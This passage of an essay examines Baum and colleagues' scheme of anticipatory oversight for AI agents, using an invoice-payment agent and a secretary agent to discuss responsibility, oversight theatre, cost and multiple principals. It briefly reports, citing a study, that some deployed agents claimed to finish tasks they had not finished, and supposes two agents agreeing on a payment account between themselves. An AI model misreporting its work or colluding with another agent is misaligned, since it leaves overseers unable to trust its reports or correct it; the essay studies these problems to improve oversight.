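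| Provider | "The agent worked as intended." | "The agent held the payment, as the manager's agenda required, and here is the record. It had no way to tell that the phone number was new. We are adding a warning for that." |

The clerk can give a justification because the screen showed the relevant facts and the clerk had time to act on them. The supplier may never speak to the clerk, but the manager can pass the clerk's account on. The manager's own answer rests on the agenda, which shows what check the manager thought was sufficient. The manager is also to blame if a careful person would have thought to protect the phone numbers, which would make this a specification failure.

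The provider has the least to explain here, because the agent did what the agenda required. If the agent had paid the new account without holding the invoice, the provider would have to explain a compliance failure, and the clerk would have nothing to answer for.

Even with the redesign, if a genuine supplier overcharges the company and the agent pays, no human will have considered that invoice. The manager can then defend only the decision to let the agent pay known accounts without approval.

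### Theatre

Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme could become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator and gives a false impression of control. A company could, for example, write an agenda and hold an inspection every Friday without changing anything. They argue that their requirements make this pretence easier to detect, because a flat list of rules doesn't count as a set of reasons, and keeping records doesn't count as comparing them with the agenda. The principal also remains answerable whether or not the oversight was only for show.

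They also hold that a principal's duty to guard against harm consists in using anticipatory oversight properly, and that theatre doesn't count as proper use. This definition protects their claim, but the supplier still has to find out whether the Friday inspections were genuine. A history of revisions would be some evidence. If the manager hasn't changed the agenda in two years, either the first draft needed no changes or nobody has been reading the record. Outsiders can check this only if somebody has to show them the history, so the defence against theatre depends on the supplier's standing as well as on the software.

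### Cost

In the redesigned case, the company still saves a great deal of time by delegating. The clerk spends ten hours a week on new accounts and the manager spends two on inspection, for a total of 12 hours, compared with 45 minutes under the old quota. Spending four minutes on every invoice would take 200 hours a week. In other cases, the oversight work might take more time than the agent saves. Baum and colleagues call the work demanding but don't estimate the hours.

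The secretary agent takes more time to oversee than the invoice agent. One simple trigger picks out most of the payments that need attention, but no trigger that simple picks out the messages that matter to a student. If the secretary agent saves the head five hours a week, and reading the record and revising the agenda take four, the head may reasonably decide that it isn't worth having.

### More than one principal

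Baum and colleagues limit their account of responsibility to one person supervising one or more agents. They leave out cases where several people share oversight, agents negotiate with each other, or the principal is an institution. Most companies fall outside these limits, including the invoice company before it named a manager.

Naming one manager helps, but Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a principal's agenda partly reproduces constraints that other people imposed. If the finance director allows only one clerk, the manager can explain how the agenda makes the best use of one clerk but can't defend the limit. The agenda could record who imposed each constraint, so that the supplier's question reaches the director. This wouldn't help much if the supplier had its own agent and the two agents had agreed on the new account between themselves.

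### Waiting until oversight is possible

A more basic objection is that current agents may not meet the requirements at all. Baum and colleagues largely agree, citing *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira and colleagues tested agents in live use and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Such false reports are especially bad for anticipatory oversight, because a principal who reads one may see nothing to revise.

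They reply that if effective oversight of high-risk agents needs an agenda of this kind, and no available system can follow one properly, then nobody should deploy those agents until a system can. They leave open whether deploying them sooner would also break the EU's AI Act.

The reply is consistent, but waiting can also cause harm. Baum, Mantel and colleagues allow that self-driving cars might be acceptable despite leaving a responsibility gap, provided they are clearly safer than human drivers in some situations and a person would have no time to consider an explanation. Someone who dies in a crash that a safer car would have avoided has a strong objection to waiting, and their family might not care much whether anyone could have explained the car's decisions.

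Many agents can be deployed with limits on what they do. The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, and ordinary software can stop it from paying a new account even if its language model is unreliable. The secretary agent has a harder job, because "students come first" calls for judgment. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Kilov and colleagues found that language models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from many others. Newer models may be better at this. Until there is evidence that they are, the head could let the agent deal with journalists and keep answering students personally.
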